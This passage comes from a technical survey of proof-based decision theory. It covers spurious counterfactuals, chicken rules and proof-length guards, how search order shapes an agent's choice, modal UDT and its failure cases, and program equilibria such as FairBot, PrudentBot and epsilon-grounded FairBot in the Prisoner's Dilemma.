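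*A solution to spurious counterfactuals for functional decision theory* presented the same idea again in 2023. It describes an agent that goes through proofs in order of length, separately for each action, and looks for a utility and a refutation at the same time. Its guard for each action stops at n, the length of the first utility proof for that action, which makes it roughly Slepnev's design with f(L) = L + 1. The post proves that any refutation of an action must be longer than n, so the agent cannot have reached its utility by first refuting the action. It does not claim more than that, because "spurious" has no exact definition. It mentions the option of extending the guard to something like n + 100, which would make the agent slower. The author later added a note that Nesov had pointed out the earlier work on the chicken rule.

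A little slack like this is useful because a refutation can be slightly longer than the proof of the spurious utility, as in the mental image example. A guard of n + 100 would probably catch a refutation that a guard of n could just miss.

Neither choice of f helps with the case in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, which is aimed at a conjecture by the researcher Scott Garrabrant. The world pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so one would say that action 1 would have paid 10. But PA proves that it pays 0:

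1. Suppose A() = 1. Then PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", since the agent takes action 1 only in that case.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
3. U pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and U pays 0.

PA cannot prove A() ≠ 1 here. Such a proof would show that there is some statement PA does not prove. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would again have proved its own consistency. A guard of any length would therefore never be triggered.

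This is close to the example the reader asked for, but the agent is not one of the three designs, and the world depends on a fact that PA cannot settle. There is no intended proof for the guard to use against the misleading one. The example still weakens Nesov's case for fast growth, because the misleading statement has a short proof and no competing proof of any length. A wide gap between an argument and its nearest competitor is therefore not reliable evidence that the argument is the natural one.

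### What the guards cost

Suppose that PA's notation has ten symbols, and that the agent finds proofs by writing out every string and checking whether it is a proof. There are about 10ⁿ strings of up to n symbols. If the agent finds the intended proofs, so that L = 300, each design has the following amount of work:

| Design | Longest proof it must check | Strings to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, N = L | 300 | 10³⁰⁰ |
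| Finite guard, G = 2L + 20 | 620 | 10⁶²⁰ |
| Growing guard, f(L) = L + 1 | 300 | 10³⁰⁰, twice |
| Growing guard, f(L) = L + 101 | 400 | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| Growing guard, f(L) = 10^L | just under 10³⁰⁰ | about 10 to the power 10³⁰⁰ |

No computer could check 10³⁰⁰ strings, so the table compares definitions rather than software. A reader of the 2010 post doubted that the agent could solve even a toy version of Newcomb's problem by listing all proofs, and Slepnev agreed that the approach was impractical.

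The differences are still large. Nesov's guard more than squares the number of strings. A guard of L + 1 just repeats the search the agent has already done. With f(L) = 10^L, the running time is doubly exponential in L, and the number of strings would have about 10³⁰⁰ digits.

Slepnev suggested that a more realistic agent might read proofs supplied by others instead of searching for them. Checking a proof takes little time, so this would make the main search fast, though it would expose the agent to malicious proof searchers. It would not speed up the guard, because the guard has to establish that no refutation exists up to a certain length, and others cannot show this by supplying a refutation.

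Both guarded agents contain a chicken rule and a tunable parameter. Theorists who want to avoid an oracle therefore can't use a safeguard in place of an arbitrary number, because a computable safeguard has to stop searching at some point. These parameters are fairly easy to set, though. With the two bills, a value that is too low can cost the agent five dollars, while one that is too high only wastes time, so the designer can leave a wide margin. A wide margin is no longer safe in worlds where proofs get longer along with the guard, or where a slow agent gets a lower payoff.

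### Worlds that outrun the guard

Slepnev himself noted that his design fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one, and that a faster-growing f only widens the gap needed for failure. The padded version of the two bills shows how this could happen. Suppose U runs a 10⁴⁰⁰-step computation, with no shortcut to the result, before it pays out the ten. The intended proof for the ten then has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ symbols. If step 1 finds a 300-symbol spurious proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0", the guard stops at 10³⁰⁰, far short of the proof that would expose it, and the agent takes the five.

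Worlds whose intended proof exceeds the time limit are easy to write down, because a short program can run a long computation. A faster-growing f does not remove them. No algorithm can decide which statements PA proves, so no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. So for any computable f, some short world program has an intended proof longer than f allows.

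For the agent to fail, the short spurious proof must also exist. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a malicious problem with both properties, but he had not found one when he published the design.

He also conceded that his correctness argument depends on how U is written, and may fail when a logically equivalent program replaces it. He did not mind, because two programs without inputs are equivalent whenever they return the same number. If the agent takes the ten, the program with the two bills is equivalent to the single line "return 10", in which the agent's choice makes no difference, and no decision theory should treat those two alike. This is a fair defence against equivalence in that broad sense, but it does not cover the padded program, which offers the same actions and payoffs and differs only in how long one payoff takes to compute. A robust agent ought to treat that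 as the same problem.

The length of the guard also determines which predictors can prove what the agent will do. If PA had a proof of A() = 10 that was clearly shorter than the guard, it would also have a proof of A() ≠ 5 within the guard's reach, and the agent would take the five. So PA has no such proof. For the agent with the fixed limit, PA likewise has no proof of A() = 10 shorter than about N symbols, because a proof of A() ≠ 5 within the limit would make the five appear to be the better choice, and the agent would take it.

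These proof-length bounds quantify Benson-Tilsen's complaint that the chicken rule sabotages the agent's self-knowledge. For L = 300, PA cannot prove the agent's choice in fewer than about 300 symbols under the fixed limit, 620 under Nesov's guard, and 10³⁰⁰ under Slepnev's. Longer proofs exist because all three agents halt on this problem. As with the oracle version, an observer who assumes PA is sound can still predict that the agent will take the ten. But in a problem such as Agent Simulates Predictor, where a weak predictor has to predict what a strong agent will do, a large margin on the guard can prevent a predictor that relies on short PA proofs from determining the agent's choice.

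## How the order of proof search decides what the agent does

A limit on proof length determines how far an agent searches, but the order of the search also matters. That order can mislead the agent even when every proof is valid and a halting oracle answers every question immediately.

### A malicious proof searcher

The clearest case is a helper program that makes an agent take the five. Slepnev published it under the name cousin_it in March 2012. The agent checks a proof P that it receives from outside, rather than searching for proofs itself. If P validly proves that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out the problem on its own.

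His first version failed because of its size. The agent's choice depends on P, so P would have to prove something about A(P), and no proof is long enough to quote the whole of itself and then say more. Slepnev therefore added a short program Q that generates the proof, so that the proof only has to mention Q:

```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 5: return 5
    else: return 10

def A(P):
    if P validly proves, for some a and u,
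       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    else: choose by other means
```

Let X be the statement "A(Q()) = 5 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 → U() ≤ 5". The program Q goes through all proofs, ignores every proof of anything else, and returns the first proof of X. The rest is an application of Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q finds it and hands it to A.
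2. A checks the proof, accepts it and returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its condition is false.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

So Q finds a proof, and the agent takes the five. A's check doesn't prevent this, because the proof contains no error.

Nesov pointed out in the comments that an ordinary searcher differs from Q only in that it accepts any proof of the right form.

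Slepnev devised the padded version of the two bills to warn that a searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could accidentally cause the same harm that Q is designed to cause.

One commenter suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no proof could rule out an action. Slepnev replied with Newcomb's problem, where the world contains two copies of the agent. If both copies share one source of randomness, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each has its own source, a random change in one copy carries no information about the other, and the agent still faces the original logical question.

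The user orthonormal asked whether the world program could do the same damage without a malicious helper. The first question was whether someone could write U so that an ordinary searcher, going through proofs by length, always finds a particular spurious proof first. The second was whether a U with access to the oracle could hide the genuine statement from an agent that uses an oracle, leaving only a spurious one for it to find. Slepnev did not know. Another commenter tried several times to answer the first question, and the last attempt relied on the claim that a statement of this form cannot hold for both actions. Slepnev replied with a counterexample, an agent that takes the ten and gets 0, for which both statements are true.

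### An honest oracle and a fixed order

Two years later Benson-Tilsen studied what search order does to an agent with no helper. The agent is Slepnev's oracle agent without the chicken rule:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        for each possible utility u, in the order fixed for a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                note u for a, and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest noted utility
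    (in a tie, the action with the highest number)
```

The model rests on three assumptions. First, the agent can use a halting oracle to check whether PA proves a statement, so proof length does not matter. Second, the world is transparent and simple, meaning that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA proves the true payoff of each action. Third, the search order is part of the agent's source code, so PA can prove statements about it.

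The third assumption does the damage. Suppose that the agent asks about 0 first when it considers the ten, and about 1 first when it considers the five:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the five. Then PA proves A() ≠ 10.
2. PA therefore proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0", along with every other statement about the ten.
3. The agent asks about 0 first, so it notes 0 for the ten.
4. For the five it notes either the true payoff, 5, or the first utility on its list, 1. Both are more than 0.
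5. So the agent takes the five. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes the five.

In steps 3 and 4, we infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds that proof and not another, which we can only do if we know the search order. If these steps were valid for every order, the mirror image of the argument would prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

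### Two numbers for each action

Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent's choice depends on only two numbers per action: the true payoff u and the first utility f on the action's list. The agent always records one of the two. PA proves the true payoff, so the search for an action stops at u if it hasn't stopped earlier. If it stops earlier, PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves every statement about what the action would pay, including the one with f, which the agent checks first, so the agent records f.

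The theorem needs a few definitions. A utility for one action outranks a utility for another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and its action has the higher number. Then:

- Action k is **above** action i if k's true payoff outranks i's true payoff.
- Action k **dominates** action i if both k's true payoff and k's first-searched utility outrank i's first-searched utility.
- An action is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

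Exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it.

Let the five have number 1 and the ten number 2. The ten is above the five, so everything turns on whether the five dominates the ten. If it does, the five is safe and the ten is not. If it doesn't, the ten is safe. The five has the lower number and loses ties, so it dominates the ten exactly when 5 > f₂ and f₁ > f₂. With the first-searched utilities written as (f₁, f₂):

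- (0, 0): 5 is more than 0, but 0 is not more than 0. The agent takes the ten.
- (1, 0): 5 and 1 are both more than 0. The agent takes the five.
- (10, 10): 5 is not more than 10. The agent takes the ten.

The Löbian argument breaks down for (0, 0) because PA cannot rule out a tie. If PA refuted the ten, the agent would note 0 for it and either 5 or 0 for the five. If it noted 0 for both, it would take the ten. To rule out that case, PA would have to prove that it does not refute both actions, and hence that it is consistent. The argument does work in the other direction. If PA refutes the five, the agent notes 0 for it and at least 0 for the ten, so it takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent takes the ten. PA then also proves that the five would pay 0, which is spurious but harmless.

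So the agent gets the right answer here from a tie-breaking rule. Swapping the two numbers, which changes nothing about the problem, makes the five win ties:

| First utility searched for the five and the ten | Payoff if the ten has the higher number | Payoff if the five has the higher number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |

The search order is a tunable parameter, and most of its settings are fragile. Tidying the list of actions, or adding an unreachable payoff of 1 at the head of one list, can change what the agent does. But the agent is very easy to predict, because an observer who knows the payoffs and the first entry on each list can find the safe action in a single pass through the actions, without an oracle.

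### Why the search has to start at the top

Benson-Tilsen derives a corollary for a designer who knows which actions and payoffs are possible, but not which action has which payoff. Only one kind of search order guarantees this designer the best available payoff, and it starts every list with the best possible outcome. If there is no best outcome, every list has to start with a formal symbol ∞ that is larger than every number.

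The proof considers the action with the lowest first-searched utility. If some possible payoff y is higher than this utility, then in some world another action yields y and dominates this one. The agent will never take the dominated action, however high its payoff.

Putting ∞ first in each list makes the search order a form of the chicken rule. U always returns a number, so PA can prove "A() = a → U() = ∞" only by proving A() ≠ a. For each action a, the agent therefore first checks whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it found such a proof, it would record ∞ as the action's payoff and take that action, or another ruled out in the same way, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA proves no falsehoods, so this never happens, and the agent goes on to find the true payoffs.

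Later in 2014 Benson-Tilsen found a simpler way to work out what such agents do, which also shows why nothing weaker than the chicken rule is enough. The method starts from the assumption that PA refutes every action, so the agent notes the first utility on each list. We then work out which action the agent would take, replace that action's entry with its true payoff, and repeat. The first action to come up twice is the one the agent actually takes.

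For the order (1, 0), the entries for the five and the ten start at 1 and 0, which favours the five. Correcting the five's entry to its true payoff gives 5 and 0, which favours the five again, so the agent takes it without using the true payoff of the ten. If both entries start at ∞, the ten wins the tie. Correcting the ten's entry gives ∞ and 10, which favours the five. Correcting the five's entry gives 5 and 10, which favours the ten for the second time, so the agent takes the ten after using both true payoffs.

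If some action does not come up before another one repeats, a hostile designer can raise the omitted action's payoff without limit and not change the agent's choice. An agent that does well in every simple world must therefore bring up every action, and so would take each one on learning that PA refutes it. This version of the result covers any agent, whether or not it keeps lists, that halts whatever the oracle answers and asks only what its actions lead to.

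The corollary concerns a guarantee over all possible payoffs, so an order that starts at 0 can still do well on a particular problem, as some orders in the table above do with the two bills. The corollary's proof also assumes that the neglected action's payoff can be arbitrarily large. If the list of payoffs is finite, however, the action with the highest number may start at the second-best payoff. For example, if the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, taking the ten can start at 5 while taking the five starts at 10. Taking the five can then displace taking the ten only if its payoff is also 10, so the agent loses nothing.

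The assumption of a transparent world excludes more. If the world contains a second agent with an oracle, PA often cannot prove what any action leads to, because it cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot exclude the case where the other agent's oracle answers yes to everything. The theorem therefore does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma between two different oracle agents. Benson-Tilsen offers the paper as only "some small evidence" that an agent which knows every logical consequence has to cripple its self-knowledge. For simple worlds the evidence is stronger, because the later argument excludes very few agents.

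### The rule inside modal UDT

Slepnev's agent in provability logic is now usually called modal UDT. Slepnev introduced it in a 2014 post under the name cousin_it, although the forum shows the later date when the post was imported. The agent's simplest form has one decision, whether to act, and one desired outcome. It acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to the outcome, or in symbols, A ↔ □(A → O).

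Slepnev works out what this agent does in four worlds. If the outcome always occurs, or occurs exactly when the agent acts, the agent acts. If the outcome never occurs, or occurs exactly when the agent does not act, the solution is A ↔ □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The agent then acts only if PA is inconsistent, so in reality it doesn't act. It gets the outcome in all three worlds where the outcome is possible.

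With more actions and outcomes, modal UDT searches from the best outcome to the worst, like Soares and Fallenstein's agent, and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If it finds no such action, it takes a default action. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that the world program may run the agent, but the agent may refer to the world only inside the provability operator □, because it cannot run the world and has to reason about it instead.

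This program has no line about refuted actions, which is why Slepnev said the chicken rule was "gone". But Demski found an implicit rule in it, the same one as in Benson-Tilsen's guaranteed order, because both searches begin with the best outcome. Fallenstein noted in a comment on the post that the 2011 oracle agent searches for only one utility per action. That older agent needed an explicit clause because it kept whichever utility it found first.

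The implicit rule is slightly weaker than an explicit one. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a post by Fallenstein, considers an agent that takes action 1 and gets the best outcome while PA proves that it does not take action 2. An explicit rule would make this impossible, but modal UDT allows it because an agent that already has the best outcome has no reason to contradict the proof.

### "Evil" decision problems

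Even with a good search order, no agent of this kind does best in every world. A LessWrong user called drnickbone showed that for any decision theory there is a problem on which it does badly while some simple rival does well, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem of provability logic. For modal UDT and two actions, the world looks like this:

```
def U():
    if A() == the action modal UDT takes in this world: return 5
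    else: return 10
```

The definition is circular, but a standard theorem of provability logic guarantees that it has a solution. Modal UDT gets 5, while a program that always takes the other action gets 10.

This is diagonalization in the opposite direction, with the world contradicting the agent. The world is still fair in the usual sense, because it does not read an agent's source code. PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff.

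A commenter replied to drnickbone's version that the rival wins only because it has information that modal UDT lacks, namely which action modal UDT takes. If modal UDT were given that information in advance, the commenter argued, it could do equally well. A theorem by Fallenstein supports this reply. For every problem that is provably fair in the sense above, one can add a true axiom to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger system, gets the best payoff any agent could get. In the first proof, the axiom states the payoff of each action. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later showed that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of PA is enough.

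The added axiom does not eliminate evil problems, since the strengthened agent is a new program with an evil problem of its own. But it is doubtful that the agent makes a mistake in any of these problems. Modal UDT would get 5 in its evil world whatever it did, so only a different program could have done better there.

### When the agent refuses the better action

Judging an agent against its alternatives requires saying what it would have got from an action it did not take. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a test for this that an observer can apply to any program. Under the test, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves "if the program takes this action, the outcome occurs" and does not prove that the program doesn't take the action. For the program that always returns Low, the test gives no answer about Med. This is much better than the wrong answer from Soares and Fallenstein's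 procedure, which led to the bad advice to return Med.

Fallenstein calls a problem fully informative if every action leads to some outcome under this test. In such problems, modal UDT always does best by the test's own standard. The agent cannot prove that any action leads to a better outcome than the best one on the observer's list, and its search stops when it reaches that outcome. However, Fallenstein then found a fully informative problem in which the agent seems plainly wrong.

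Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 1": return 0
    return 10
```

PA never proves that an agent won't take an action it does take. So any agent that takes action 1 gets 10, including the one-line program "return 1", but Modal UDT takes action 2.

To see why, let C be the sentence "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1".

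1. Suppose PA proves C. In this world, taking action 1 while PA refutes it pays 0, so PA also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".
2. Suppose further that the agent takes action 1. PA proves "A() = 2 → U() = 5" from the code of U, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. The agent can have returned 1 only because PA proves that action 1 pays 10, or proves that it pays 5.
3. Either statement conflicts with the payoff of 0 in step 1. PA therefore proves A() ≠ 1.
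4. Steps 2 and 3 derive C from the assumption that PA proves C. PA can follow the derivation, so by Löb's theorem it proves C outright.

If the agent took action 1, then by C, PA would prove the false statement that it doesn't. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

Fallenstein explains the result in terms of models of PA, the structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. The agent in effect evaluates an action by looking at all the models in which it takes that action. The chicken rule, explicit or implicit, ensures that such models exist. But if the agent doesn't take the action in reality, these models are strange and contain a "proof" that it doesn't. This does no harm in most worlds, but here the payoff depends on whether such a proof exists, so the agent sees a payoff of 0 in every model where it takes action 1.

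An explicit chicken rule does not help, because the same Löbian argument still applies. With the rule, the agent could take action 1 either because the rule triggers, which requires a refutation of action 1, or because it had proved that action 1 yields 10, which leads to a refutation once PA has proved C.

The observer's test does not detect a problem either. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, and it does not refute action 1, because in this world modal UDT would take any action that PA refuted. So according to the test, action 1 leads to 0 and the agent was right to refuse it. The world is also close to what orthonormal asked about in 2012, because the oracle confirms only the misleading statement about action 1 and never the one that matches what an agent would get by taking it.

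The actual payoffs depend only on the action, 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, as in a fair problem, even though the world checks what PA can prove about the agent. PA cannot prove this dependence because it cannot prove that its own theorems about the agent are true. Fallenstein's optimality theorem requires that proof, so it does not apply. The agent in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* goes wrong in a similar way, but there the payoff depends explicitly on the consistency of PA. In Fallenstein's world the safeguard causes the failure, since the agent's readiness to contradict a proof creates the models that lead it to avoid action 1.

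A stronger proof system fixes this case. Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". If PA were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, and the agent would return action 1 at once. A PA proof of A() ≠ 1 would therefore give a PA proof that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA would then be inconsistent. The new axiom rules that out, so the agent can prove that PA does not prove A() ≠ 1. It concludes that action 1 yields 10, and takes it. But if one line of U is changed so that the payoff depends on what the stronger system proves, the new agent again does not take action 1.

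## Programs that predict each other, with proof limits or random stopping

Modal UDT gets only half its possible payoff in Fallenstein's world because of Löb's theorem, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs the theorem can lead to the better outcome, mutual cooperation. Each player submits a program, the programs read each other's source code, and each returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different program.

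The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would run each other forever. Replacing the run with a search for a proof avoids this loop, and so does stopping the run at random.

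### FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) == C": return C
    else: return D
```

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because the code seems consistent with both copies cooperating and with both defecting. Barasz and colleagues prove that they cooperate, and credit the proof to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

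1. From the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Slepnev's malicious helper used the same kind of self-fulfilling proof to make an agent take the five. The outcome depends on which statement the code tries to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Swapping the actions in the same argument shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default.

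In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They use a proof system in which swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches are the same except for this swap, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates when it actually defects, which soundness rules out. So both searches fail, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates, whatever proof limit the two programs share.

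Two FairBots can cooperate despite differences that would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating. They can be written in different programming languages, and they can even use formal systems that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". An axiom like the first one made Slepnev's oracle agent take both boxes.

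FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to look for this second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its proof search fails, and PA alone cannot prove that the search fails.

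The strength of that second system is a tunable parameter. A much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk, but no fixed strength is enough for all of them. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K, whose cooperation depends on stronger consistency assumptions as K grows. They report that if an agent defects against DefectBot and bases its action only on what it can prove about its opponent's actions, it fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for large K.

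### A limit on the length of proofs

Like the oracle agent, FairBot is not computable without a limit, so FairBot_k checks only proofs of up to k symbols. This seems to make cooperation between two copies impossible, because a proof that retraces the other copy's search would be far longer than k symbols.

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, showed that the programs do not need to retrace it. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement that mentions the number k. The theorem then says:

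If PA proves "for every k above k₁, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]", then for every k above some threshold k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

Let φ[k] be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this implication from the code, so the condition of the theorem holds, and the copies cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

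The threshold exists because the search limit k has to leave room for the whole proof about FairBot_k. The proof has to include k itself, which takes about log k symbols, and the rest of the argument, which has a fixed length because it covers all large k at once. Suppose the fixed part takes 2,000 symbols and the proof also includes k ten times in binary. With k = 2,000, the proof has 2,110 symbols and the search misses it. With k = 3,000, it has 2,120 symbols and the search finds it. With k = 1,000,000, it still has only 2,200 symbols. In terms of the finite guard, lengthening the search barely lengthens the proof it has to find.

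These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem does not establish how large k₂ is. Critch's derivation assumes that the formal system can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker, polynomial bound in ℓ, which they prove for a specific system. They checked the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but they too show only that a threshold exists.

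If the proof limit k is too small, both copies defect and get 1 each instead of 3. They are still safe from exploitation, because that depends on the proof system being sound and not on the limit. Critch (2016) proved that FairBots with limits m and n cooperate, even if the limits differ, as long as both exceed some threshold r. If one program's limit is too low for it to find a proof, it defects, and the other program defects too because it cannot prove that its opponent cooperates. A designer can therefore choose a generous limit without knowing the opponent's, and the main drawback is a longer search.

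The limit causes more trouble when a program has to prove that another program's search fails, because that proof can be longer than any the search was allowed to cover. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound system cannot contain such a proof, since finding it would make the program cooperate. The program therefore defects, but any proof that it does so must be longer than k symbols.

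For this reason, the outcome of some simple matches is unknown. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs searches for a proof that its opponent is the exact program CUPOD, and cooperates unless it finds one. It cooperates with FairBot_k because this search fails. FairBot_k can reciprocate only if it proves, within k symbols, that a search of length k fails. If it could, the formal system would have a proof of about k symbols that it contains no contradiction of length up to about k, and whether such short proofs exist is an open problem. A bounded PrudentBot faces the same difficulty when it checks how a FairBot treats DefectBot. Moving to a stronger formal system solved this for the unbounded version but does not solve it here, so the designer has to give this check a larger proof-length limit.

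### Cooperating with probability ε

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids proofs altogether with a program now called the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
def EpsilonFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return opponent(EpsilonFairBot)
```

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the "last move" is what the opponent does in a simulation.

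When two copies play with ε = 0.05, each run has a 5% chance of stopping and a 95% chance of starting another simulation, so a chain contains exactly d simulations with probability 0.95^d × 0.05. The average is 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations, and about 0.6% of chains contain 100 or more. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate with certainty. The value of ε affects only how long they take.

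Against DefectBot, the program cooperates one time in twenty and gets 0 instead of 1, so its average payoff is 0.95. DefectBot gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, much less than the 3 its owner could have had by cooperating.

The payoffs also determine how large ε may be. Suppose the opponent defects with probability q. The opponent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, but loses 3 whenever EpsilonFairBot copies a defection, which happens with probability (1 − ε)q. The opponent's expected net gain is therefore q × (1 − 3(1 − ε)), which is positive only if ε is above 2/3. Oesterheld's result has the same bound.

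| ε | Average number of simulations against a copy | Loss against DefectBot | DefectBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Two copies with ε = 0 never halt, but a positive ε for just one of the two players is enough to make both halt. Between 0 and 2/3, a small change in ε changes the running time and payoffs only slightly. This makes ε much easier to set than k, because the outcome jumps from mutual defection to mutual cooperation at a value of k that nobody has calculated.

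How ε enters the code matters more than its size. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent cooperates and then cooperates with a probability ε higher than that. According to the post, the problem is that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With ε = 0.05, NicerBot still cooperates with certainty against an opponent that defects 5% of the time, so the opponent's average payoff is 3.05. Against EpsilonFairBot with the same ε, the same opponent averages about 2.91.

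### When the two designs meet

CliqueBot and its rivals defect against each other, but Oesterheld proved that FairBot and EpsilonFairBot cooperate. EpsilonFairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action, so PA proves that if FairBot cooperates, EpsilonFairBot does too. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that EpsilonFairBot cooperates. PA therefore proves that if EpsilonFairBot's cooperation is provable, EpsilonFairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that EpsilonFairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

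PrudentBot needs an adjustment because EpsilonFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires the opponent to provably defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with EpsilonFairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a θ of 0.95 works. With a θ of 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and EpsilonFairBot also defects 95% of the time. Both ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.99 look reasonable on their own, and each program still cooperates with its own copies, so neither designer would notice the problem by testing a program against itself.

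### Three players and shared randomness

Random stopping works less well with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers three programs that each cooperate immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. If h is the probability that a run ever finishes, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because either the run stops immediately or both of its simulations have to finish. The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), so a run has about a 5.3% chance of ever finishing.

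Their remedy is to decide the depth first. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and takes as its time step the count of numbers before the first one below ε. The program then simulates all the programs at every earlier time step by giving them the same sequence with numbers removed from the front. Since every simulation has a lower time step than the program that started it, the process ends with probability 1. For small ε, the expected running time is still infinite because the same simulations recur, but storing and reusing their results makes it finite.

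If all players can read the same random sequence, such programs can achieve almost everything that CliqueBot-style comparisons can. Cooper and colleagues prove that if an achievable combination of average payoffs gives each player more than the others could limit that player to, some equilibrium produces it. Slepnev had objected that sharing randomness between copies of an agent lets the agent locate its copies, but these programs already receive their opponents' code.

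Without shared randomness, some of these equilibria disappear. In one of their examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. The other two pirates can punish a defector, but only if both hire the lawyer in the same game.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and this stays constant across all of the others' simulations. Each of the other two programs then detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. If both hire a lawyer whenever they detect it, they do so together in only 9/16 of games, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they defect in return instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 the first pirate would get from cooperating.

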